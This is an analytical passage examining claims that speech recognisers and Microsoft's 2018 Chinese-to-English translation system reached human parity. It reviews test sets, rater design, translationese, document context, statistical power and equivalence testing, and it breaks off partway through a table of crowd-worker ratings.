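The first collection has quiet recordings of children aged 7 to 11, and the researchers had used part of it for the extra training. The second has noisier recordings of children who were still learning to read, some of whom broke words up or spelled them out. Most of its clips are single words, so a recogniser has no surrounding sentence for context. "Children's speech" is therefore too broad a category for a parity claim. In the listening experiments with Dutch children, recognisers did about as well as adult listeners, but the experimenter had chosen clear clips.

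Whisper's results on meetings better isolate the effect of the microphone. Its error rate was 16.9% when each speaker wore a headset and 36.4% with one distant microphone. These results are from 2022, and current recognisers probably do better, but the gap shows how much accuracy a company can lose by using one microphone on the table instead of headsets.

Speech recognition is harder still in everyday life at home. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen, 2025) used recorders that young children in English-speaking families wore all day. A large Whisper model got an average of 51% of the words wrong in the speech of nearby adults, which was often faint or covered by noise. People wrote the reference transcripts from the same recordings, so a patient listener could understand much of the speech, but nobody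 measured how closely two such listeners would agree.

### A worked case from American radio

In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues (2026) measured how closely human transcribers agreed with each other. For the Pew Research Center, they transcribed about 172,000 hours of religious radio with Whisper Large v3 Turbo. To check the quality, they had people transcribe 599 short clips, and had a second person independently transcribe 100 of them. The machine transcripts differed from the human ones in 5.14% of the words, and the two human transcripts differed from each other in 2.57%.

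Bestvater and colleagues call the gap modest. It is small in absolute terms, between two and three words in a hundred, but the machine's error rate is exactly double the human rate. The true ratio could be larger, because the human rate counts disagreements between two people. Each is presumably at fault about half the time, which would give a single transcriber an error rate of roughly 1.3%. These human errors also inflate the machine's figure, and removing them leaves about 3.9%, or three times the single transcriber's rate.

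This estimate assumes that the transcribers rarely made the same mistake. It also does not account for shared conventions. Two people following the same instructions will agree on how to spell words and transcribe hesitations, and a machine without access to those conventions will look worse than it is. The evidence still favours the human transcribers, although their figure comes from only an hour and a half of speech, a sixth of what the machine was scored on.

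A better recogniser might not have changed that. On the Open ASR Leaderboard's short clips, Transcribe makes 31% fewer errors than the version of Whisper that Pew used. The same improvement on the radio clips would lower the error rate to about 3.6%, still above 2.57%.

The average also covers a wide range of material:

| Radio clips | Machine's word error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
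| Sermons and services | 3.87% | 3.17–4.72% |
| News, traffic and weather | 4.11% | 3.27–5.13% |
| Discussion and commentary | 5.73% | 4.51–7.23% |
| Callers and audience | 7.55% | 5.30–10.21% |
| Clips with good sound | 4.65% | 4.10–5.28% |
| Clips with poor sound | 7.30% | 5.41–9.54% |

Callers speak without a script and over the telephone. Two human transcribers would probably also disagree more about callers' words than about sermons, but Bestvater and colleagues report only one overall figure for human disagreement. It is therefore unclear whether the machine is close to human level on sermons and well behind on callers, or behind by a similar factor on both.

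### Invented text

Some remaining errors are unlike those a person would make. Radford and colleagues found that larger Whisper models confused similar-sounding words less often, but that other failures were more persistent. Besides getting stuck in repetition loops, Whisper could skip the first or last words of a segment. It could also produce a transcript unrelated to the recording, which researchers usually call hallucination.

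This is possible because the decoder chooses each word from both the sound and the text so far. When the sound is faint or absent, the choice can depend mainly on the text, and the decoder writes something that would be plausible in a transcript. Early versions of Whisper, for example, often guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many of the web transcripts used in training included them. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without names.

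Other remedies are applied after the model has produced its output. Whisper's program checks how much each piece of output can be compressed, because text that repeats in a loop compresses very well. If the compression ratio is too high, the program tries again with more randomness. It also discards output when the model gives a high probability that nobody is speaking and has low confidence in its words. Radford and colleagues describe these measures as a workaround. Newer models don't necessarily hallucinate less. Lathouwers and colleagues chose the second version of Whisper Large over the third because earlier work had found fewer hallucinations with it.

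An average error rate barely reflects invented passages. If a recogniser has an error rate of 4% on 1,000 clips of 50 words, replacing everything the speaker said in one clip with 50 invented words would raise the overall rate to about 4.1%. Fifty misheard instances of "a" and "the", spread over the whole set, would have the same effect on the rate and do far less harm. An invented passage is also harder for a reader to notice than a garbled one, because it reads well.

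An error rate also cannot be calculated for a clip with no speech, because that would mean dividing by zero reference words. Bestvater and colleagues reasonably left out one such clip, but any text the machine invented for it did not count as an error. They also removed music before transcription, which probably prevented some invented text.

Inserted words made up about a third of the machine's errors on the radio clips, based on the separate rates for AM and FM stations, compared with about an eighth for Microsoft's 2016 system on Switchboard. This is only weak evidence that the newer design adds more words that weren't spoken, because some of the insertions may be real words that the human transcriber left out.

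Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the median and spread of error rates alongside the average. In their tests, every group of speakers had some clips that the recogniser transcribed without errors and others that it got almost entirely wrong. Counting the clips whose transcript is unrelated to the audio would be an even more useful measure of invented text.

Some researchers now try to find the reliable transcripts and discard the rest, much as a human transcriber marks a passage as unclear. Kocharov and colleagues trained a program to predict which transcripts were good, partly by checking whether a small and a large Whisper model agreed. The average error rate was 16% on the 30% of the speech it kept, compared with 51% without filtering, and at least half of the kept transcripts had no errors. Lathouwers and colleagues accepted a transcript only if it exactly matched the text the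 child was supposed to read. This kept 42.0% of the quiet clips and 18.1% of the noisy ones, and at least 98.3% of the kept transcripts were correct.

### The "Human Parity Zone"

Claims of parity have continued. In July 2026, Foster (2026), who works for AssemblyAI, announced in *Universal-3.5 Pro Realtime is the only model in Coval's Human Parity Zone* that the company's recogniser had matched or beaten people in both accuracy and speed. The claim is based on a leaderboard run by another company, Coval, which publishes its code and tests 29 real-time recognisers on the same clips.

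To enter the zone, a recogniser needs an error rate of 4% or less, the upper end of the 2% to 4% range that the announcement gives for professional transcribers in optimal conditions. It must also begin its output within about 200 milliseconds, the typical pause before a person replies in conversation. AssemblyAI's recogniser averaged an error rate of 3.40% over a week, and Google's, in second place, averaged 4.21%.

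The announcement includes no human transcripts of these clips, so the human baseline comes from other recordings and possibly other scoring rules. Professional transcribers had error rates of 5.1% to 6.1% on Switchboard. Also, no one meets both requirements at once, so a machine that does has not matched any actual person. A professional who gets 3% of the words wrong has time to replay the recording, while someone who answers within 200 milliseconds isn't writing a transcript.

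Coval's average mixes clean LibriSpeech audiobook recordings with 897 clips of people talking spontaneously to voice assistants, and the announcement doesn't give separate results for the two. If, for example, half the scored clips were audiobooks with an error rate of 2%, an average of 3.4% would mean 4.8% on the conversational clips, which is outside the zone. The result is good evidence that AssemblyAI had the most accurate of these live recognisers that week. To support a claim of parity, Coval would need professionals to transcribe the 897 conversational clips, and would need to report the transcribers' error rate next to the machine's.

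## The 2018 blind rating of Chinese to English news translation

The human baseline for Coval's "Human Parity Zone" came from other recordings, whereas for its 2018 translation claim, Microsoft had the same raters score human and machine translations of the same sentences without telling them which was which. Microsoft's system used neural translation, which Google had put into service 18 months earlier. Google had claimed only that machine translation was getting closer to the level of average human translators.

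### From phrases to whole sentences

Google Translate had used phrase-based translation since 2006. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) explains that a phrase-based system breaks a sentence into words and short phrases and translates them largely independently. A neural system processes the whole sentence before it starts to produce a translation. Early neural systems were usually less accurate than phrase-based ones on very large collections of text, because they were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated.

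Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe how Google dealt with these problems. They used deeper networks, split rare words into pieces ("feud" becomes "fe" and "ud"), and favoured translations that covered all of the source sentence. As in Whisper, an encoder network produces a list of vectors, here $x_1, \dots, x_M$ for the pieces of the source sentence, and a decoder network writes the output one piece at a time. Before each new piece, an attention mechanism gives every source position $t$ a relevance score $s_t$, which depends on the decoder's current state. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and averages the vectors:

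$$p_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{M}\exp(s_u)}, \qquad a = \sum_{t=1}^{M} p_t\,x_t$$

The decoder uses the average $a$ to choose the next word. When that word is a verb, for example, most of the weight can fall on the Chinese verb, wherever it is in the sentence.

### How Google measured the gap

For each of six translation directions, Google sampled 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news websites. Raters fluent in both languages saw the phrase-based, neural and human translations side by side and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

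| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |

Wu and colleagues summarise the last column as a 60% reduction in translation errors, but they calculated the percentage from quality scores, not error counts. It is the neural system's gain over the phrase-based system divided by the human translators' lead over the phrase-based system. For Chinese to English, that is 0.57 divided by 0.94. The shortfall from a perfect score of 6 fell by only about 25%, from 2.31 to 1.74. The 60% therefore depends on how good the human translations were, and worse ones would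 have made Google's progress look greater.

Human translations still scored higher in all six directions, though only slightly in some. Wu and colleagues found human and neural translations nearly indistinguishable in some cases, on what they call "relatively simplistic and isolated sentences". They add that raters did not always understand a sentence well enough to judge its translation. Le and Schuster wrote that machine translation was "by no means solved" and that the system still dropped words and mistranslated names. Google nevertheless used the system for all Chinese to English requests, about 18 million a day.

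Wu and colleagues also found evidence that automatic scores are a poor guide at this level. Extra training to improve the BLEU score raised it from 40.4 to 41.2 on an English to French test, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

### Microsoft's system

Microsoft started from a newer design, the Transformer, which uses attention within each sentence as well as between the source and the translation, so each word's vector can use information directly from any other word in that sentence. Hassan and colleagues trained the basic version on 18 million Chinese-English sentence pairs and then added several techniques.

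Some of these used a reverse network, which translates from English into Chinese. In dual learning, the main network translates a Chinese sentence $x$ that has no human translation, and the reverse network calculates how probable the original Chinese is, given the English $y$. Training makes this quantity as large as possible on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid y)\right]$$

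A translation that leaves out a name will score badly, because the reverse network cannot recover it. The reverse network also translated ordinary English sentences into Chinese to create more training pairs. The Chinese in these pairs might be clumsy, but the main network learned to produce the English side, which people had written.

Because a normal decoder builds on the words it has already produced, an early mistake can spoil the rest of the sentence. Microsoft's "deliberation network" adds a second decoder that receives the complete draft and can change an early word based on a later one. The researchers also trained networks that produce the English from right to left, using a training method that favored agreement with the left-to-right networks.

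Finally, they combined the models. In Combo-6, the combination that raters scored highest, nine networks each produced eight candidate translations of a sentence. A separate program then chose among the candidates, up to 72 per sentence, partly by how closely each one matched the original Chinese when the reverse network translated it back. Some of the nine networks had also trained on 35 or 50 million extra sentence pairs.

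The basic network had a BLEU score of 24.2. The score rose to 25.6 with the machine-made training pairs, 26.5 with dual learning, 27.4 with the second decoder and 28.4 with the combination. The best entry at WMT in 2017, from the Chinese company Sogou, had scored 26.4.

### The test set and the human translations

The sentences came from WMT's 2017 news test. According to WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), its organisers took equal amounts of Chinese and English text from online newspapers from August 2016 and had each half professionally translated into the other language. About half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences were therefore translations from English.

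Hassan and colleagues compared their system with three human translations into English. A translation agency's staff produced the most important one from scratch, with instructions not to use online translation. They produced another by post-editing (correcting) the output of Google Translate. The third was WMT's own reference translation, which Hassan and colleagues knew contained errors.

Hassan and colleagues describe the WMT reference as crowd-sourced, although WMT planned to use professionals. Both could be true, since Hassan and colleagues say that agencies sometimes pass work on to crowd workers, who often start from machine output. The BLEU scores give some support to the suspicion that this happened here. Google Translate scored 33.6 against the WMT reference, well above Combo-6's 28.1, even though raters put Google's translations last. Against the from-scratch translation, Google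 scored only 17.7 and Combo-6 scored 20.7. Someone may have used Google Translate in making the WMT reference, but Google could also have trained on the reference after its release. Because the reference's origin is uncertain, a machine that beats it has not necessarily beaten a professional translator.

### How the raters scored single sentences

Microsoft used direct assessment, with scores from 0 to 100. At WMT in 2017, raters compared each translation with a reference, but Microsoft's bilingual crowd workers saw the Chinese sentence instead. They used a slider running from "Not at all" to "Perfectly" to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, so good style could raise a score only indirectly, if at all.

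Each round had 15 workers and nine entries: the three human versions, three Microsoft combinations, Sogou's system, and the public services of Microsoft and Google. Three workers scored each translation. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded anyone who failed to notice them.

Some people give higher scores than others, so the researchers standardised each score $r$ using the average $\bar{r}_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ of that rater's own scores:

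$$z = \frac{r - \bar{r}_a}{\sigma_a}$$

If one rater's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, a 90 from the first and a 70 from the second both become a z-score of +1. An entry's average z-score determines its rank.

The researchers then used a rank-sum test to decide which differences were significant. The test ranks two entries' scores together and checks whether one entry's scores rank higher more often than chance would explain. A line separates two groups of entries only if every entry above it is significantly better than every entry below it. The group above the highest line is the winning cluster, and WMT treats its members as tied.

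The rank-sum test, which WMT also used, may not have been the most sensitive choice. It ignores which scores belong to the same sentence, although the raters had scored every entry on every sampled sentence. Hassan and colleagues say that one can use a paired test, which compares the two scores for each sentence. A paired test usually detects smaller differences, because a hard sentence tends to lower both scores.

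### The scores

The main result combines three rounds on one sample of sentences, with at least 1,827 scores per entry:

| Entry | Average score | Average z-score | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 | 1 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 | 1 |
| Microsoft Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 | 1 |
| Microsoft Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Human, post-edited | 67.3 | 0.141 | 2 |
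| Sogou | 62.3 | −0.094 | 3 |
| Human, WMT reference | 62.1 | −0.115 | 3 |
| Microsoft Translator, October 2017 | 56.0 | −0.398 | 4 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 | −0.468 | 4 |

The scores for Combo-6 and the from-scratch translation differ by half a point out of 100. The raters could tell good systems from weaker ones, since they scored Combo-6 almost seven points above Sogou's system and 13 above Microsoft's public service. The parity claim therefore applied to a research system, and the translations Microsoft's customers were getting in October 2017 were much worse.

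The 1,827 scores contain less information than the number suggests. They cover only about 200 different sentences, and nearly the same workers scored them in all three rounds. Hassan and colleagues also ran one round on each of three other samples, which gives a better idea of how the result varies with the text:

| Sample and round | Human, from scratch | Combo-6 | Human, post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
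| Sample 1, first round | 0.186 | 0.256 | 0.129 |
| Sample 1, second round | 0.233 | 0.225 | 0.154 |
| Sample 1, third round | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.141 |
| Sample 2 | 0.212 | 0.177 | 0.044 |
| Sample 3 | 0.251 | 0.147 | 0.247 |
| Sample 4 | 0.254 | 0.179 | 0.127 |

The from-scratch translation scored higher than Combo-6 on all three other samples, though they shared the winning cluster each time. If the two were equally good, this would happen one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence of a human advantage. The average lead on these samples was 0.071. In the main result, a gap of 0.070 between Combo-4 and the post-edited translation was significant, with about as many scores as these three samples have together. A combined test of the three might therefore have found a significant human lead, but leaving out sample 1 would be unfair to the machine, and the average lead over all four samples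 is only about 0.05. Hassan and colleagues chose not to combine different samples because doing so might distort the standardised scores.

Whether a translation is judged to be at parity can depend on the number of ratings. In the second and third rounds on sample 1, each with 600 scores per entry, the post-edited translation shared the winning cluster with the from-scratch translation. When the researchers combined all three rounds, for 1,800 scores per entry, the post-edited translation fell into the second cluster, although the translations and sentences were the same.

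### The case for Microsoft's claim

Microsoft's evaluation was stricter than usual for the field. It required a score for every entry on every sampled sentence and three raters for each translation, neither of which WMT required. Microsoft also repeated the test with different sentences and different combinations of models. The system's developers had no access to the two new human translations. Microsoft based its claim on a comparison with the from-scratch version, which was the best of the three human versions in the main result.

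Microsoft did not choose an unusual test set to help its system. In the years before 2019, WMT routinely built its tests from equal amounts of text originally written in each language. In 2019, it limited the tests for established language pairs, including Chinese and English, to text originally written in the source language.

Microsoft made the result easy to check by releasing *Translator Human Parity Data* (2018) on the same day as the paper. The release contains the new human translations, the output of the three combinations, and every raw score with an anonymous rater number. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, praised this openness and agreed that the evaluation followed best practice. They still wanted more scrutiny, because a statistical tie with a professional translator has more serious implications than a tie between two machines.

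Hassan and colleagues limited their claim to Chinese to English news, and in Microsoft's announcement Ming Zhou added that the system had yet to be proven on real-time news. Some of the publicity was less careful. The opening sentence of Microsoft's Translator blog post *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018) credits the system with "the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English" without mentioning news.

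### What the result supports

Bilingual crowd workers judged how accurately single sentences from one news test conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. Their scores did not differ significantly between three Microsoft research systems and one agency's from-scratch translation. This narrow result met the statistical definition of parity that Hassan and colleagues adopted. It was remarkable for 2018, but it does not establish that the translations were equally good. To support equivalence, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then show that the true difference was smaller.

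In a sample of 500 sentences translated by Combo-6, the researchers found wrong words in 7.6%, bad grammar in 6.3%, missing words in 5.5% and errors in names in 4.4%. They did not report the same check for the human translations, so these percentages don't show whether Combo-6 made more mistakes than the translators, or different kinds.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) identified three features of the evaluation that might have favoured the machine. First, half of the Chinese sentences had originally been written in English. Second, the raters were bilingual crowd workers, but Microsoft's paper gives no details of their translation experience. Third, the raters saw sentences in random order, so they could not check whether a translation fitted the rest of the article.

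## Repeat experiments with other texts, raters and context

Microsoft had released its translations and ratings, so other researchers could have the same texts judged again under different conditions. Three groups had done so by mid-2019. Each found that Combo-6, Microsoft's highest-scoring combination, was worse than the from-scratch human translation in at least some respects. But each group changed several conditions at once, so working out which changes mattered takes some care.

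### News from Chinese and from English newspapers

Half of Microsoft's test had first been written in English and then translated into Chinese, so the machine was in effect translating it back into English. Toral and colleagues expected this to be easier than translating original Chinese. Translators tend to simplify (for example, using one word where the writer used several synonyms), spell out what the writer left implicit, and prefer conventional grammar. This leaves fewer ambiguities for the next translator, human or machine, to resolve.

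To check for simplification, they divided the number of distinct words in a text by its total number of words. In samples of equal length, this ratio was 0.193 for the original Chinese and 0.171 for the Chinese translated from English, so the original Chinese used about 13% more distinct words.

Five people who knew both languages then ranked three translations of each sentence: the from-scratch human one, Combo-6's and Google Translate's. They went through each article in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after the one they were judging. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that rates each competitor by how often it beats the others:

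| Source text first written in | Sentences | Human | Combo-6 | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 299 | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| English | 204 | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |
| Both | 503 | 1.59 | 1.23 | −2.82 |

The human translation was significantly better on the original Chinese. On the sentences from English newspapers, Combo-6 was slightly ahead, but not significantly.

Microsoft's own raters had shown the same pattern. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the ratings behind Microsoft's main result by original language, after removing the quality-control items:

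| Source text first written in | Different sentences | Human, from scratch | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The tie was therefore the average of a human lead on one half and a machine lead on the other. The samples are small, but Toral and colleagues also analysed Microsoft's ratings from all four samples together, using a statistical model that accounted for sentence length and differences between raters. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). When they fitted the model to those sentences alone, the lead was significant.

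The easier source text may not be the only reason Combo-6 did well on the other half. Toral and colleagues had native speakers check the human translations in that half, and the checkers found grammatical errors and mistranslations in both the Chinese and the English. One original English sentence was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). Microsoft's human translator, working from the Chinese, wrote "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Both professional translators in the experiment preferred Combo-6's version, "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Toral and colleagues suspect that inexperienced translators wrote the human translations, or that someone poorly corrected machine output. Leaving out this half therefore removes some weak human translations as well as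 some easy source text.

Translated source text also raises the scores of other systems. Graham and colleagues found that 28 of the 30 Chinese to English entries at WMT in 2017 and 2018 scored higher on it, by 3.6 points on average, and that the average difference for English to Latvian was 18 points. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, by Zhang and Toral, reports inflated scores across 17 translation directions and some changes in the ranking of systems. The inflation does limited harm when all the entries are machine translations, because most benefit to a similar degree. It is more serious in a parity test, because in Microsoft's ratings Combo-6 gained over 6 points from translated source text while the human translation gained very little.

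This objection seriously weakens the claim as most readers would understand it, because few people need a machine to translate Chinese text that was itself translated from English. But Microsoft's literal claim was parity on the 2017 test as WMT had built it, and the objection does not refute that.

### Whole articles and single sentences

Läubli and colleagues tested the effect of context in a 2018 experiment. They used only articles first written in Chinese, so translated source text can't explain their results. They hired professional translators with an average of about 14 years of experience. Four judged adequacy, and another four judged fluency without seeing the Chinese.

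Each translator compared the human translation with Combo-6's on 50 whole articles and on 104 single sentences in random order, and could declare a tie. The researchers also scrambled the words of some translations to catch anyone who wasn't reading carefully. They later discarded half of the single-sentence judgements because the translators who made them had also seen the articles the sentences came from.

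| Judgement | Human better | Tie | Combo-6 better | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 86 | 19 | 103 | 0.24 |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 104 | 22 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 36 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 57 | 44 | below 0.001 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which ignores ties and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two translations were equally likely to win.

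On adequacy, the translators preferred the human translation in 46% of untied judgements when they rated single sentences and 58% when they rated whole articles. If the judgements were independent, chance would produce a change that large only about 1% of the time. On fluency, they already preferred the human translation in 62% of untied judgements of single sentences, and the rise to 69% for articles could easily be chance.

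The articles contain errors that raters would miss if they saw only one sentence at a time. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Combo-6 called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In an example from the 2020 paper by Läubli and colleagues, Combo-6 called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. It also wrote "his family" when referring to a female Olympic shooter. Combo-6 translated each sentence separately, and a system that processed the whole article might avoid many of these errors.

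The fluency result surprised the researchers, because neural translation was known for its fluency. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that most of the adequacy judges were native Chinese speakers, who may have rated Combo-6's literal translations more favorably. Microsoft might have found that human translations scored higher, even without adding context, if it had asked its raters about fluency as well as accuracy.

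The adequacy result for whole articles is weaker than its p-value suggests. The translators often disagreed, as the researchers measured with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is how often two raters agree and $P(E)$ is how often they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For adequacy on whole articles, kappa was 0.13. One translator preferred Combo-6 on 26 of the 50 articles, and another preferred it on only 10.

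Several translators also judged the same articles, so their judgements weren't independent. By majority vote, the human translation won on adequacy in 50% of articles and Combo-6 in 32%. The 2018 paper describes a single set of 50 articles, which would make the count 25 to 16, with a sign-test p-value of about 0.2. The 2020 article describes two separate sets, which would make the count 50 to 32 out of 100 articles, a borderline significant result. The fluency result holds either way, since the majority preferred the human translation in 66% of articles and Combo-6 in 24%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the human translation read better, and suggestive evidence that context revealed errors of meaning.

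### Professional translators and other raters

Toral and colleagues had two professional Chinese-to-English translators and three language-technology researchers without translation qualifications rank the translations. For text originally written in Chinese, the professionals' rankings gave the human translation a TrueSkill score of 2.25 and Combo-6 a score of 1.20, a significant difference. The researchers' rankings gave scores of 1.32 and 0.94, which did not differ significantly. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers.

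Toral and colleagues think non-experts overlook subtle differences and are therefore more forgiving of machine errors. They cite an earlier comparison in 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine output higher than professional translators did and corrected very little of it.

Two professionals and three researchers are too few to show much about either group, and one of the researchers completed only 18 of the 49 articles. All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect how well they knew English. Unlike Microsoft's raters, none of the five was a crowd worker.

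Other results suggest that the choice of raters mattered less than the source text. Läubli and colleagues had professional translators judge the adequacy of single sentences translated from articles originally written in Chinese. The translators rated Combo-6 slightly higher than the human translation, but the difference was not significant, so professional judges alone were not enough to overturn Microsoft's finding. In a later experiment by Graham and colleagues, crowd workers did rate the human translation higher. Professional raters are still useful because they agree with each other more, so they need fewer judgements to detect the same difference.

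### A second human translation

The 2020 article by Läubli and colleagues brings together the results of the two 2018 groups and adds a test of the human baseline. The researchers bought a second professional translation of the original Chinese articles from a different agency, which had a native English speaker check the text afterwards. Professional translators then compared the versions in pairs. The table shows the results for whole articles, with ties making up the rest:

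| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| First human translation against Combo-6 | 52% to 37% | 50% to 22% |
| Second human translation against Combo-6 | 50% to 41% | 61% to 18% |
| First human translation against second | 64% to 27% | 34% to 44% |

The rows come from separate rounds of judging, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the first agency's translation beat the second agency's on adequacy by a wider margin than it beat the machine's. If two professional translations of the same articles can differ this much, a finding of parity depends heavily on which one the researchers buy. If Microsoft had used the second translation, its case for parity would have been stronger on adequacy and weaker on fluency.

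Läubli and colleagues say that the translators did not significantly prefer the second human translation to Combo-6 on adequacy. That is true for whole articles, but for single sentences they preferred the human translation in 46.6% of 416 judgements and Combo-6 in 34.6%, or about 194 to 144. The sign test the paper used elsewhere would give a p-value below 0.01 for this difference. Combo-6 was therefore probably slightly less adequate than even this weaker human translation.

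One of the researchers, who is bilingual, also marked errors in 150 sentences from each version without being told which version was which. The table counts the sentences with at least one error of each kind:

| Error | First human translation | Second human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
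| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Other errors that only context reveals | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The first human translation had significantly fewer errors than Combo-6 in every row except the last. The second left out words more often than the machine did, probably because the editor cut content to make the text read smoothly. For example, the edited version omitted "recently" from a sentence about executives of the retailer Suning meeting Apple.

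The last row suggests that context was only part of the problem. Some of the wrong names were inconsistencies that show up only across sentences, but most of Combo-6's extra errors were ordinary wrong words, many of which a careful judge could have noticed in a single sentence.

The comparison between the columns is more reliable than the counts. Microsoft found wrong words in only 7.6% of Combo-6's sentences, compared with 57% here. Original Chinese is harder to translate, but a gap that wide must come mostly from differences in how strictly the markers judged.

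### Why a tie does not show equality

Microsoft's claim also depends on treating a statistical tie as parity. A tie is stronger evidence of parity when the test has more power, which is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for power of at least 80%.

Suppose that judges prefer the human translation 55% of the time, and that there are no ties. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

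$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\times\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

independent judgements. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The terms they multiply measure how much single judgements vary, first if the true share is 50% and then if it is 55%. The difference to be detected is in the denominator and the whole fraction is squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

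With 100 judgements, the result is significant only if about 60 or more favour the same side. If the true share favouring the human translation is 55%, that happens about 17% of the time. An experimenter who stopped at 100 judgements would therefore report no significant difference about five times out of six, even though the preference is real.

Microsoft's ratings of original Chinese come close to this example. In the proportions Graham and colleagues report, the human translation scored higher on 51 of the 92 sentences, or 55%, and Combo-6 on 41. (The caption of their table reverses the direction, but that would mean Google Translate beat the human translation on 88% of the sentences.) Microsoft had collected 828 scores for each set of translations, but Graham and colleagues argue that the sample size is 92, because repeated scores for one sentence provide little information about the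 others.

They were also the first in this dispute to calculate statistical power. The peer-reviewed version of their work is *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020). They calculate that the rank-sum test that WMT and Microsoft used needs a little over 500 different sentences to detect a 55 to 45 split with 80% power. They criticise Läubli and colleagues for using as few as 55 documents. Low power is a weaker objection to that experiment than to Microsoft's, because low power mainly causes researchers to miss differences, and Läubli and colleagues found one. But small experiments that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it, so the 52% to 37% preference on adequacy may be too large.

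Averages can also hide differences between sentences. Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* that findings of a tie between machine and human translation are based on scores combined over large test sets. A machine could tie on average by doing slightly better on many easy sentences and much worse on a few hard ones, and a reader might well prefer the human translation because of those few.

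To support a claim of equality, researchers can use an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. They might decide in advance, for instance, that the two translations count as equal if judges prefer the human one between 45% and 55% of the time. The test then assumes that the true share lies outside this range and asks whether the data rule that out, with one test against 45% or less and another against 55% or more. In practice, the translations pass if the 90% confidence interval for the share lies entirely within the range:

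$$0.45 < \hat{p} - 1.645\,\text{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{p} + 1.645\,\text{SE} < 0.55$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and SE its standard error. With 100 judgements the interval extends about 8 points either side, so even an exact 50–50 split would fail. If the translations really are equal, about 860 independent judgements give an 80% chance of passing. A small or careless experiment therefore makes it harder to claim equality.

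When Läubli and colleagues tested adequacy on single sentences, judges preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 untied judgements. That share does not differ significantly from half, but its 90% interval runs from about 40% to 51%, so the translations would not pass an equivalence test either. At most, one can conclude that judges probably did not strongly prefer the human version.

People can reasonably disagree about the choice of 45% to 55%. A publisher of medical leaflets might want a much narrower range than someone who skims foreign news. Läubli and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence.

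### A larger repeat with crowd workers

Graham and colleagues then repeated the evaluation with only original Chinese articles and far more sentences. They again used crowd workers and scores from 0 to 100, but showed each translation's sentences in the order of the article. They collected 13,214 ratings from 131 workers and kept the half that came from workers who passed the quality checks. Workers also rated each document as a whole.

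| Translation | Sentences rated | Average score (z-score) | Documents rated | Average score (z-score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 902 | 80.3 (0.143) | 114 | 78.9 (0.184) |
| Human, post-edited | 904 | 76.6 (0.038) | 107 | 77.5 (0.090) |
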